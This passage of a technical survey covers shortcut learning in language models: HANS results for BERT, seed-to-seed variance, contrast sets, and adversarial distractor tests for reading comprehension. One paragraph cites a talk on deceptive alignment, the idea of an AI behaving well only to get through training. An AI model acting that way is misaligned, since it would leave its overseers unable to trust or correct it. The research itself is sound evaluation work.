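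That leaves 128 counterexamples, or about one in every 3,000 training pairs. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Over three passes through the training set, which is usual for BERT on MNLI, such pairs make up fewer than 400 of about 1.2 million examples. McCoy and colleagues expect any dataset collected in the same way to have this weakness.

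### How HANS works

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five for pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and five for pairs where it does not. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

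HANS keeps its three groups of examples separate. In the overlap group, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of premise words, and in the subsequence group it is never a grammatical unit of the premise. A model's score on one group therefore does not depend on how it handles examples that fit a narrower rule.

Two further controls rule out other explanations for a wrong answer:

- **Plausibility.** If a test included "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", a model could reject the second sentence just because books don't read. In the core vocabulary of HANS, every noun can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs.
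- **Familiar verbs.** "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". But a model that had only met "believed" before a noun, as in "I believed the man", could hardly be expected to know this. The templates therefore use only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the template needs.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in these examples. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge but does not rule it out. McCoy and colleagues took each model's most probable MNLI label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Merging neutral and contradiction before training gave similar results.

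A model that always answers "entailment" gets half of HANS right, the same as guessing. The informative score is therefore accuracy on heuristic-inconsistent examples, where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues chose three models that represent sentences in different ways, and also included BERT. They expected the model that ignores word order to adopt the overlap rule, the one that reads words in sequence to adopt the subsequence rule, and the one that uses parse trees (diagrams of a sentence's grammar) to adopt the constituent rule.

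| Model | How it represents a sentence | MNLI | Overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | unordered words | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | words in sequence (an LSTM) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | a parse tree supplied with the sentence | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | a pretrained transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models scored between 93% and 100% on the examples where the heuristics give the right answer. They behaved almost exactly as if they followed the heuristics. The expected pairing of each model with a particular heuristic did not appear. DA cannot distinguish two orders of the same words, so it could only rely on word overlap. ESIM can distinguish them, but it scored just as low as DA on the examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

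BERT got 16% of the overlap examples right, but its accuracy varied widely between constructions. It got 39% right where the premise joins two nouns with "and", as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got 25% right with prepositional phrases, 18% with relative clauses, and 0% with both passives and plain swaps of subject and object.

BERT's accuracy on the constituent examples was just as uneven. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but it never did so for "The lawyer danced".

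People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors did not follow the models' pattern. After excluding 105 crowd workers who got simple control questions wrong, McCoy and colleagues found that the remaining 95 were right 76% of the time. An earlier study had measured 92% for crowd workers on MNLI. Three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers did about equally well when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%), so they were not simply following the heuristics.

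### Is the data or the model to blame?

A network could fail HANS because it cannot represent the grammar involved, or because training on MNLI did not require it to use that grammar. Earlier research had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset had erased this ability. But SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on some examples after training on the same data, so the architecture also matters.

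To test the role of the data, they added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM scored at least 99%, and both did slightly better on MNLI. SPINN scored at least 90% on every part of HANS. DA got only 26% of the heuristic-inconsistent overlap examples right, because many of them depend on word order. On MNLI, DA lost six points and SPINN lost three.

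A perfect score after such training may only mean that a model has memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore retrained the models five more times, leaving out six of the thirty types of example each time, and tested them on the missing types. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Type left out of training | Correct answer | BERT trained on MNLI alone | BERT trained on MNLI and the other types |
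|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | non-entailment | 25% | 97% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" | non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" | entailment | 100% | 96% |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" | non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, …" | entailment | 100% | 3% |
| Passive | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
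| Passive | entailment | 100% | 0% |

BERT handled the two adverbs well, although the added data included neither type of sentence. It had apparently learned to use the adverb instead of treating the rest of the sentence as true. Its 100% on "unless" is less impressive, because it also answered "non-entailment" to almost every "because" sentence, having replaced one crude rule with the opposite one.

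One retraining run left out only the non-entailed passives, and another left out only the entailed ones. Both times, BERT gave the missing passives the label of the passives it had seen in training.

The added examples also helped somewhat on a different word-order test that used comparisons, such as one animal being nastier than another. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The gain may have been smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

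In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations more sharply. If BERT already represents subjects and objects but has not learned to use them for inference, a few examples of one construction should be enough to teach it to do so, and the improvement should extend to other constructions. If it lacks the representations, it should need many examples of each construction.

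They took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For instance, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set. Some labels were wrong, since if a seller met a buyer, the buyer also met the seller. Accuracy on MNLI still stayed at 84%.

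Adding 1,215 pairs to the training set raised BERT's accuracy on the heuristic-inconsistent overlap examples in HANS from 28% to 73%, averaged over many training runs. BERT got 53% of the subject-object swaps right with 101 pairs and all of them right with 405, about 0.1% of the training set.

Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs did not target, from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on relative clauses. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label did not help, so BERT needed grammatical examples and not just evidence that word order is unreliable.

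Passives were again the exception, with accuracy of only 13% with swapped pairs and 1% when Min and colleagues added passive sentences instead. They conclude that BERT represented most of the relevant grammar without using it, but that pretraining may not have given it enough information about passives.

If 405 examples among nearly 400,000 are enough to make BERT take subjects and objects into account, its bias toward the overlap rule was weak. This fits the earlier finding that overlap is only partly a low-sensitivity rule, and that a rule can use word order without being much more sensitive.

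### Runs that differ only in their random seed

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the random order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

On MNLI's development set, any two of the 100 models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526. Their answers varied much more on parts of HANS. The scores below, except those in the first row, are for heuristic-inconsistent examples.

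| Test examples | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Overlap: prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Overlap: relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Overlap: nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Overlap: passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All overlap examples | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| All subsequence examples | 1% | 14% | 5% |
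| All constituent examples | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The BERT model in the original HANS paper, which scored 16% on overlap and 0% on swaps, came from an unlucky run. Comparing two architectures on HANS using one run of each can be badly misleading.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found the same instability in several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Adjusted for dataset size, the smaller BERT's scores varied 11 times as much on HANS as on MNLI. They explain this by splitting the variance of a model's accuracy on *n* examples into two parts:

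variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × (sum of the variances of single answers + sum of the covariances between answers)

The second part is much larger, because a model's answers to similar examples tend to change together. If a model's 1,000 answers on swaps were independent, each with a 19% chance of being right, the standard deviation of its score between runs would be about 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation was 17 points. The 1,000 examples come from one template, so a run that answers one differently tends to answer many differently. The wide range therefore reflects a few differences in how the models handle grammar.

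Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these differences in the weights of the same 100 models. They took two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and tested the mixtures

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

for values of α between 0 and 1. If the error on MNLI (measured by the loss, the quantity that training minimises) rises along the way, a barrier separates the two models. If it doesn't, they lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions.

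The 100 models fell into two basins. The 12 models in the smaller basin averaged 10% on the heuristic-inconsistent overlap examples, compared with 30% for the other 88, but their MNLI accuracy was only half a point lower. The reported averages and spreads imply that basin membership accounts for roughly 30% of the variance in the overlap scores, so most of the variation lies within the basins.

However, models in the larger basin tended to do worse on the constituent examples, where the heuristic requires knowing which words form a unit. Juneja and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to use grammar and then adopted a shortcut based on it, while the models in the smaller basin treated a sentence as an unordered set of words.

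Longer training did not reliably move models out of the basin with the cruder rule in a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the edge sometimes drifted out, but models near the centre moved further in. RoBERTa, with its longer pretraining, had no clear basins. In BERT, training only the top classifier before training the whole network also largely removed the basins.

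### Does training select one solution?

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two views of what determines how a trained model behaves on new kinds of input. The views differ on path dependence, which is the extent to which small changes in training can have lasting effects on the model. If it is low, researchers can predict the result by asking which solution is simplest, but if it is high, they have to account for the order in which a network learns things.

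*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on whether AI systems could learn to behave well only to get through training, cites the 100 BERT runs as evidence of high path dependence. The speaker still leans slightly towards low path dependence, partly because some networks trained on arithmetic settle on an exact algorithm after a long period of apparently aimless training.

The BERT runs rule out the strongest version of the low-sensitivity account, in which training always finds the least sensitive function that fits the data. The 100 models fit MNLI about equally well, yet they gave different answers to the same simple sentences. At most, a preference for low sensitivity makes some solutions more likely than others.

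However, none of the 100 models got more than 4% of the passives right, or more than 14% of the subsequence examples. Something in the data, the pretrained weights or the training method pushed every run towards the same mistakes on these examples. Whether a model used word order in a plain sentence depended much more on chance, as one would expect if the competing rules were about equally sensitive.

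McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that BERT's training is equally likely to arrive at any of many solutions. As remedies, they propose models with stronger built-in biases or training data with grammar varied enough that the bad solutions fail.

Juneja and colleagues found that sharpness was a poor predictor of a model's overlap score, and much less informative than which basin the model was in. This does not fit easily with the theory of sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin linked sensitive functions to sharp solutions, where a small change in the weights does a lot of damage, so one might expect models that rely on overlap to sit in flatter regions than models that use grammar. The result is only weak evidence against the theory, because the theory concerns long inputs and the average damage from a small change, while Juneja and colleagues measured the worst damage. A more direct test would be to measure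 the sensitivity of the 100 models, whose weights are public, and compare it with their HANS scores.

### How much of the failure is unfamiliar grammar?

The main criticism of HANS is that it tests more than reliance on overlap. To change the correct label while keeping the overlap complete, a test writer has to change something else, such as the grammar. A model can fail because it never learned how that grammar affects entailment, even if it does not use the overlap rule.

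Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise. They tested a smaller BERT and a larger RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI, entailment | High-overlap MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
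| RoBERTa | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On HANS, RoBERTa seems to rely heavily on overlap, with a gap of nearly 44 points between the two labels. On MNLI's high-overlap pairs, the gap is less than four points. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions that HANS uses often and MNLI rarely, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". They also point out that a model that simply applied the overlap rule would not produce the large differences seen between HANS subcases.

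HANS also differs from MNLI in sentence length and word overlap, as Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) note in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*. MNLI sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens, and the two sentences in a pair may share only one or two of them, while HANS sentences are shorter and share all but one or two.

But the MNLI pairs are probably too easy a test. A ten-word hypothesis can contain one word that the premise lacks and still count as high-overlap. If that word is "not" or "never", a model can get the pair right with the keyword shortcut. Complete overlap without entailment is very rare in MNLI, so most of these pairs probably contain at least one word that the premise lacks. They also come from the same writers as the training data and carry the same cues. RoBERTa's 93.6% therefore doesn't show that it has avoided shortcuts.

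Unfamiliar grammar can't explain all of BERT's errors either. Pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", use very simple grammar, yet BERT got only 19% of them right on average. After training on 405 swapped pairs, it got them all right, so it could tell the two sentences apart. The swaps are the best evidence in HANS that BERT relied on overlap. Its failures on passives, which persisted after the same training, are better evidence of missing knowledge.

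### Why a model should not ignore overlap

Joshi and colleagues also object to treating overlap as something a good model would disregard. Unlike a director's name in a film review, which is irrelevant to the label, overlap is necessary for it but not sufficient, as this example with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" illustrates:

| Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | entailment |
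| The teacher paid the doctor. | neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor. | neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | entailment |

Replacing a shared word with another that fits the sentence usually removes the entailment, unless the two words mean nearly the same thing. Overlap therefore has a high probability of necessity. Its probability of sufficiency is lower, because many pairs with complete overlap are not entailments. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so overlap is spurious by their definition even though a model still needs it.

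They tested the implications for training by comparing overlap with a truly irrelevant feature. They added two exclamation marks to a quarter of MNLI's hypotheses. Of the altered hypotheses, 90% were labeled neutral, so the marks predicted the label without affecting it.

In one experiment, they trained RoBERTa on examples with the feature, balanced so that it no longer predicted the label, and tested it on examples without the feature. This worked for the exclamation marks. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, because the two groups require different knowledge. For example, a high-overlap pair may depend on knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may depend on knowing that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

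In another experiment, they gradually removed each feature from RoBERTa's internal vectors. Removing the exclamation-mark feature did little harm. Removing the overlap feature sharply lowered accuracy on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, where the overlap rule fails. To get these pairs right, a model has to detect which words match before it can check how they relate to each other.

Asael and colleagues take the opposite view, that the shared words should give no indication of the label. Their model enforces this by starting with all three labels equally likely, whatever the shared words are. It then estimates how probable the full text of a pair is given its shared words and each possible label, and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

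The model had almost no bias towards the labels suggested by shared words alone, but it got only 64% of MNLI right, compared with 86% for an ordinary model. Even on examples where the shared words suggest the wrong label, it scored 66%, compared with the ordinary model's 80%. Asael and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the difficulty of generating whole sentences, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy a model loses by not relying on overlap.

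The two positions are also closer than they seem, because the backwards model still receives the shared words and can use them in combination with the rest of the text, as Joshi and colleagues say a good model must. The positions differ on whether overlap should count as evidence on its own. In ordinary text it probably should, because a hypothesis that introduces a new person or event is less likely to follow from its premise.

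## Shortcuts in reading comprehension and the contrast-set test

Shared words mislead question-answering models too. SQuAD questions often reuse words from the sentence that contains the answer, so a model can find that sentence by matching words, without working out what the question asks. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared this shortcut with two others. An invented passage shows how the three differ:

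*Mara Lind founded the museum in 1931. Her nephew sold it to the city in 1958. A plan to buy the museum shop failed in 1975.*

The question is "When did the city buy the museum?", and the correct answer is 1958.

| Shortcut | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Take the answer from the first sentence. | 1931 |
| Word matching | Take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question ("buy the museum"). | 1975 |
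| Type matching | Take a phrase of the type the question asks for, here a date. | any of the three years |

The position rule ignores everything after the first sentence and uses the question only to choose a phrase within that sentence. Type matching needs little more than the question word, and it is always right when the passage has only one phrase of the type that word calls for. Word matching compares the question with every sentence, so it resembles the overlap rule in NLI and fits the low-sensitivity account least well.

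### Answering without the question or the passage

The counterpart of a hypothesis-only classifier is a model that sees only the question or only the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained such models on several datasets. They gave the passage-only models a random question with each passage, and the question-only models a passage of random words with the candidate answers scattered among them.

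| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CNN news articles | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What news articles | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next one, choosing from ten candidates. A question-only model, which sees just the incomplete sentence, got 50.6% right, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a dataset of short stories generated from templates, a question-only model got 91%, compared with 93% for a model with the full input.

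Some of these comparisons reflect a weak model more than the data. When the missing word was a verb, a question-only memory network scored 55.7%, slightly more than the 52.5% it scored with the story. But the same kind of network got only 35.0% of the missing names right with the full input, less than half the score of the stronger model in the table, so it may have been bad at using the story.

SQuAD did best, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. SQuAD 2.0 is different, as Elazar and colleagues' partial-input models showed. However, a low partial-input score only rules out shortcuts that ignore one of the inputs completely. It doesn't rule out type matching or word matching, because they use both inputs.

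### Distractor sentences

A test from the year before had already shown that SQuAD models relied on matching. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that looked like an answer to the question but wasn't. They built it in four steps:

1. Change some words of the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
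2. Choose a false answer of roughly the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and discard any sentence that contradicts the correct answer.

This produced up to five versions of each sentence, and each model was scored on the version that lowered its score most. The average F1 of sixteen published models, all older than BERT, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a randomly chosen version, it still fell to about 47. People's scores fell much less, from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random version and to 79.5 with the worst version.

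The models seem to make these errors by matching words. In the four models Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. The models did better when the question shared a long run of words with the original paragraph. For one model, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared a four-word sequence with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. When a question shared such a sequence, the sentence containing the real answer presumably matched it better than the added sentence did.

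This error can be described as too much or too little sensitivity, depending on the comparison. The model is oversensitive to the added sentence, since its answer changes when the correct answer does not. But Jia and Liang describe the underlying fault as "overstability". The model treats a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution as if it were about ABC's domestic distribution, so it is insensitive to the words that distinguish the two.

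Training on distractors did not fix this. One model's F1 on the test rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after training on similar examples. But when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

### Which shortcut a model learns first

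Shinoda and colleagues tested which shortcuts models rely on most when several are available. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on questions solvable by any of three shortcuts (position, word matching and type matching), then tested them on questions solvable by only one. On both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, a dataset of real search queries, the models did best throughout training on the questions solvable by position. They also did better on questions solvable by word or type matching than on questions where all three shortcuts failed, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

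The researchers ran a similar test on two multiple-choice datasets, RACE and ReClor. One shortcut was to pick the option containing the word most strongly associated with correct answers ("and" in RACE, "a" in ReClor). The other was to pick the option with the largest share of words from the passage and question. By the end of training, the models relied more on the single-word shortcut, as the low-sensitivity account would predict.

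Early in training, however, they relied more on overlap. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a transformer's attention may be able to detect shared words from the start, whereas the model needs hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" predicts the answer in this dataset. This fits the earlier point that overlap may be a simple feature for a pretrained encoder. How easily a model learns a shortcut therefore depends on what its encoder already computes as well as on how much of the input the rule uses.

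To put a number on this, they measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers to someone who already has the questions. The model trains on a small first portion of the data and predicts the next portion, then trains on both and predicts the one after that, and so on. Each correct answer costs

−log₂(probability the model gave it)

bits, so a rule that the model picks up early makes all the later answers cheap. The figures below are in thousands of bits, for training sets where only the named shortcut works.

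| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | single word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | single word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

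RACE has four options per question, so guessing takes two bits per question, or 6,000 bits for the 3,000 questions in this test. The single-word shortcut reduces that total by more than 90%, while the overlap shortcut reduces it by only about a third. On SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, the position shortcut takes the fewest bits in three of the four comparisons. The exception is RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching takes fewer.

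Shinoda and colleagues also plotted how the training loss changes around models that use each shortcut. Models that used the preferred shortcuts tended to sit in flatter and deeper regions. This fits Hahn and Rofin's theory, which suggests that low-sensitivity rules have flat solutions. But the support is weak because the researchers judged flatness by eye along two random directions and did not measure sensitivity.

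Finally, they varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails, using training sets of 4,000 or 5,000 questions. BERT did equally well with and without the shortcut's help once that share reached 70% for position, 80% for the single word and 90% for overlap. For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every share. They conclude that the shortcuts models learn most readily are also the easiest to remove by adding counterexamples. The remaining gaps may not be due to shortcuts, because a question whose passage contains only one date is easier for any reader, including one who understands the passage.

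### How contrast sets work

Contrast sets avoid that problem by comparing each question with an edited version of itself. Gardner and colleagues start from an ordinary test example *x*, called the pivot. Around it lie all the inputs that differ from it only slightly, each with its own correct answer. A contrast set is a sample of these:

C(x) = some pairs (x′, y′), where x′ is close to x and y′ is the correct answer to x′

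The definition doesn't specify how to measure closeness, and the experts rely on their own judgement. They list the abilities that a dataset should test, then edit pivots to target each one. For example, a BoolQ paragraph states that every US president since John Adams has lived in the White House. The original question is "Does the president live in the White House?", and the edited one is "Did George Washington live in the White House?" The answer changes from yes to no, though most of the words are the same.

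The main score is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every member right, including the pivot. If the pivot x and its edit x′ have different answers, a model *f* can pass the set only if f(x) ≠ f(x′). Consistency therefore measures whether a model is sensitive where the task requires it, which neither average sensitivity nor ordinary accuracy does.

Gardner and colleagues also point out in *Competency Problems* that the number of an input's edited neighbours with a different answer is a lower bound on the sensitivity of the task's true function at that input. This bound is only approximate for text because experts often change several words at once.

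Unlike a contrast set, an adversarial example is meant to change the model's answer without changing the correct one, as Jia and Liang's distractors are. A model that always gave the same answer would pass every adversarial test on questions it originally got right, but it would fail every contrast set in which the correct answer changes.

### Contrast-set scores in 2020

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, five of which test reading comprehension. For each dataset, they took a model trained on the original data that was at or near the best available.

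| Dataset | What it tests | Original questions | Edited questions | Consistency | Edits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref | working out who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| ROPES | applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
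| MC-TACO | how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

(The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, accuracy for BoolQ, and exact matches for ROPES and MC-TACO.)

All five models did at least 15 points worse on the edited questions. On ROPES, RoBERTa got both versions right in 17.6% of the sets. If its success on one version were independent of its success on the other, the figure would be about 15.5%. A right answer to the original question was therefore hardly any evidence that RoBERTa could answer the edited one.

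Consistency is not comparable across datasets, because larger contrast sets are harder to get completely right. BoolQ has the largest contrast sets but also the highest consistency, so its model's errors must be concentrated in a minority of those sets.

The edited questions might be harder than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions themselves, and nobody answered questions they had edited. On ROPES their score fell from 76.0 to 73.0, a fifth as much as RoBERTa's. On Quoref it fell from 95.2 to 88.4, almost half as much as the model's, so those edits probably made the questions harder. They did not run this check for DROP, BoolQ or MC-TACO.

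For DROP there is other evidence that difficulty is not the main cause. The researchers sorted 100 edited questions by type of edit:

| Edit | Model's F1 |
|---|---|
| Add a step of reasoning | 67.5 |
| Reverse part of the meaning, such as "shortest" to "longest" | 53.2 |
| Change the order of events | 47.3 |

The model did best on the edits that most clearly make a question harder and worst on those that change the order of events. In the original data, questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the paragraph, so a model could answer them by position. Reordering the events breaks this shortcut without requiring any new skill.

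One of the other datasets, which tests parsing, provides a clear example of a low-sensitivity rule. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If there are only two possible attachments, these figures imply that the parser kept the same one in about three-quarters of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues infer that it mostly chose whichever of the verb and the noun goes better with the preposition, and ignored what came after the preposition. *Competency Problems* supports this inference by showing that many combinations of verb and preposition in the training data were statistically associated with one attachment.

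Gardner and colleagues describe consistency as an upper bound on how well a model's decisions match the correct ones near the pivot, because experts can try only some of the possible edits. Although they wrote all their own contrast sets after the datasets were released, they recommend writing them before release, because editors who know how existing models fail may target those failures.

### Scores of more recent models

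Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested two prompted models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3, on DROP's contrast sets and on CondaQA, a dataset about negation. Each CondaQA set contains an original passage and three edits. One rephrases the negation, one changes its scope (what it applies to), and one removes it. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In the scope edit, only the car survives, which changes the answer to whether he could still use his guitar.

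| | People | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, original questions (F1) | 96.4 | 84.3 | 70.9 |
| DROP, consistency | not measured | 53.5 | 35.5 |
| CondaQA, original passages | 91.9 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| CondaQA, consistency on rephrasing | 93.6 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| CondaQA, consistency on change of scope | 86.5 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| CondaQA, consistency on removal | 88.2 | 56.9 | 67.3 |
| CondaQA, consistency on the whole set | 81.6 | 45.9 | 48.5 |

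On DROP, o3-mini's consistency was well above the 2020 fine-tuned model's 39.0, while Llama's was slightly below it. On CondaQA, both models handled rephrasing much better than edits that can change the answer. The gap between rephrasing and scope edits was about 14 points for each model and 7 for people. The models' main weakness was therefore that they responded too little to meaningful changes, rather than too much to harmless ones.

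The same researchers tested whether a language model could write contrast sets more cheaply. They had GPT-4 Turbo produce questions and edits for both datasets, refining their prompts over several rounds. Other researchers generally preferred its edits to the human ones because its edits followed the guidelines better. But GPT-4 Turbo's edits were easier for models than the human edits, and the models ranked in a different order on them. So a contrast set can consist of valid edits and still miss the failures that human editors expose.

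No one appears to have published contrast-set scores on these datasets for models released in 2026, which are much stronger than o3-mini and Llama 3.3. The nearest measure is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 simple questions arranged in families of four related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the questions in a family. The result shows that models in 2026 can still be inconsistent despite high accuracy. It doesn't show whether shortcuts in reading are the cause, because most of the errors came from misreading images and the related questions are not edits designed to change an answer.

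### When edits remove cues

If edited examples reveal shortcuts, adding them to a dataset might also remove the cues behind them. *Competency Problems* works out when this happens. Take a word *i* that predicts a label because biased writers rejected examples of the other label at rate *r*. Someone then edits randomly chosen examples and relabels them. Two quantities describe the edits that end up containing the word:

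- The edit sensitivity *s* is the probability that the edit changed the label.
- The flip rate *e* is the probability that the edit added the word, rather than keeping it from the original.

If these quantities are independent of each other and across words, the share of edited examples containing the word that have its favoured label is

P(favoured label | word) = (1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r)

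With two labels, the cue is gone when this equals 1/2. Gardner and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when r = 0, e = 1 or s = 1/2. If r = 0, there was no bias to start with. If e = 1, every occurrence of the word in the edited data is new, which would require removing the word wherever it was and adding it wherever it was missing. Gardner and colleagues consider this impractical for language. The remaining option is s = 1/2, which means changing the label half the time.

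Suppose that *r* is 0.5 and that editors always leave the word in place (e = 0). The formula then gives:

| Share of edits that change the label | Share of edited examples with the favoured label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 100% | 33% |

Edits that always change the label reverse the cue instead of removing it. Contrast-set edits usually do change the answer, but if each edited example stays with its original, the two shares are 67% and 33%, which average to exactly half. (The same is true for any *r*.) A word that appears in both versions then doesn't help predict the label, which is a good reason to score the whole set and not just the edits.

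The words that editors add or remove can create new cues, even in data that had none. Someone who wants to reverse an answer is likely to add "not" or "never", so whether a word is new is no longer independent of whether the label changed. Gardner and colleagues say that human editors cannot realistically satisfy the independence assumptions, and they treat the result as a guideline that editors should change the label about half the time and keep checking the edited data for cues. The BoolQ and film-review edits described earlier are consistent with this result.

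### Testing on a different dataset

Writing contrast sets takes expert time, up to 65 hours for ROPES. Many researchers instead test a model on an existing dataset from another source, assuming that a model that relies on shortcuts will do badly on it. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for ten models fine-tuned on SQuAD, five popular downloads and five they trained themselves.

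They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets and by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to the question's words or the first named entity of the right type. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. The average drop ranged from 3.6% for a large ELECTRA model to 7.2% for the smaller BERT.

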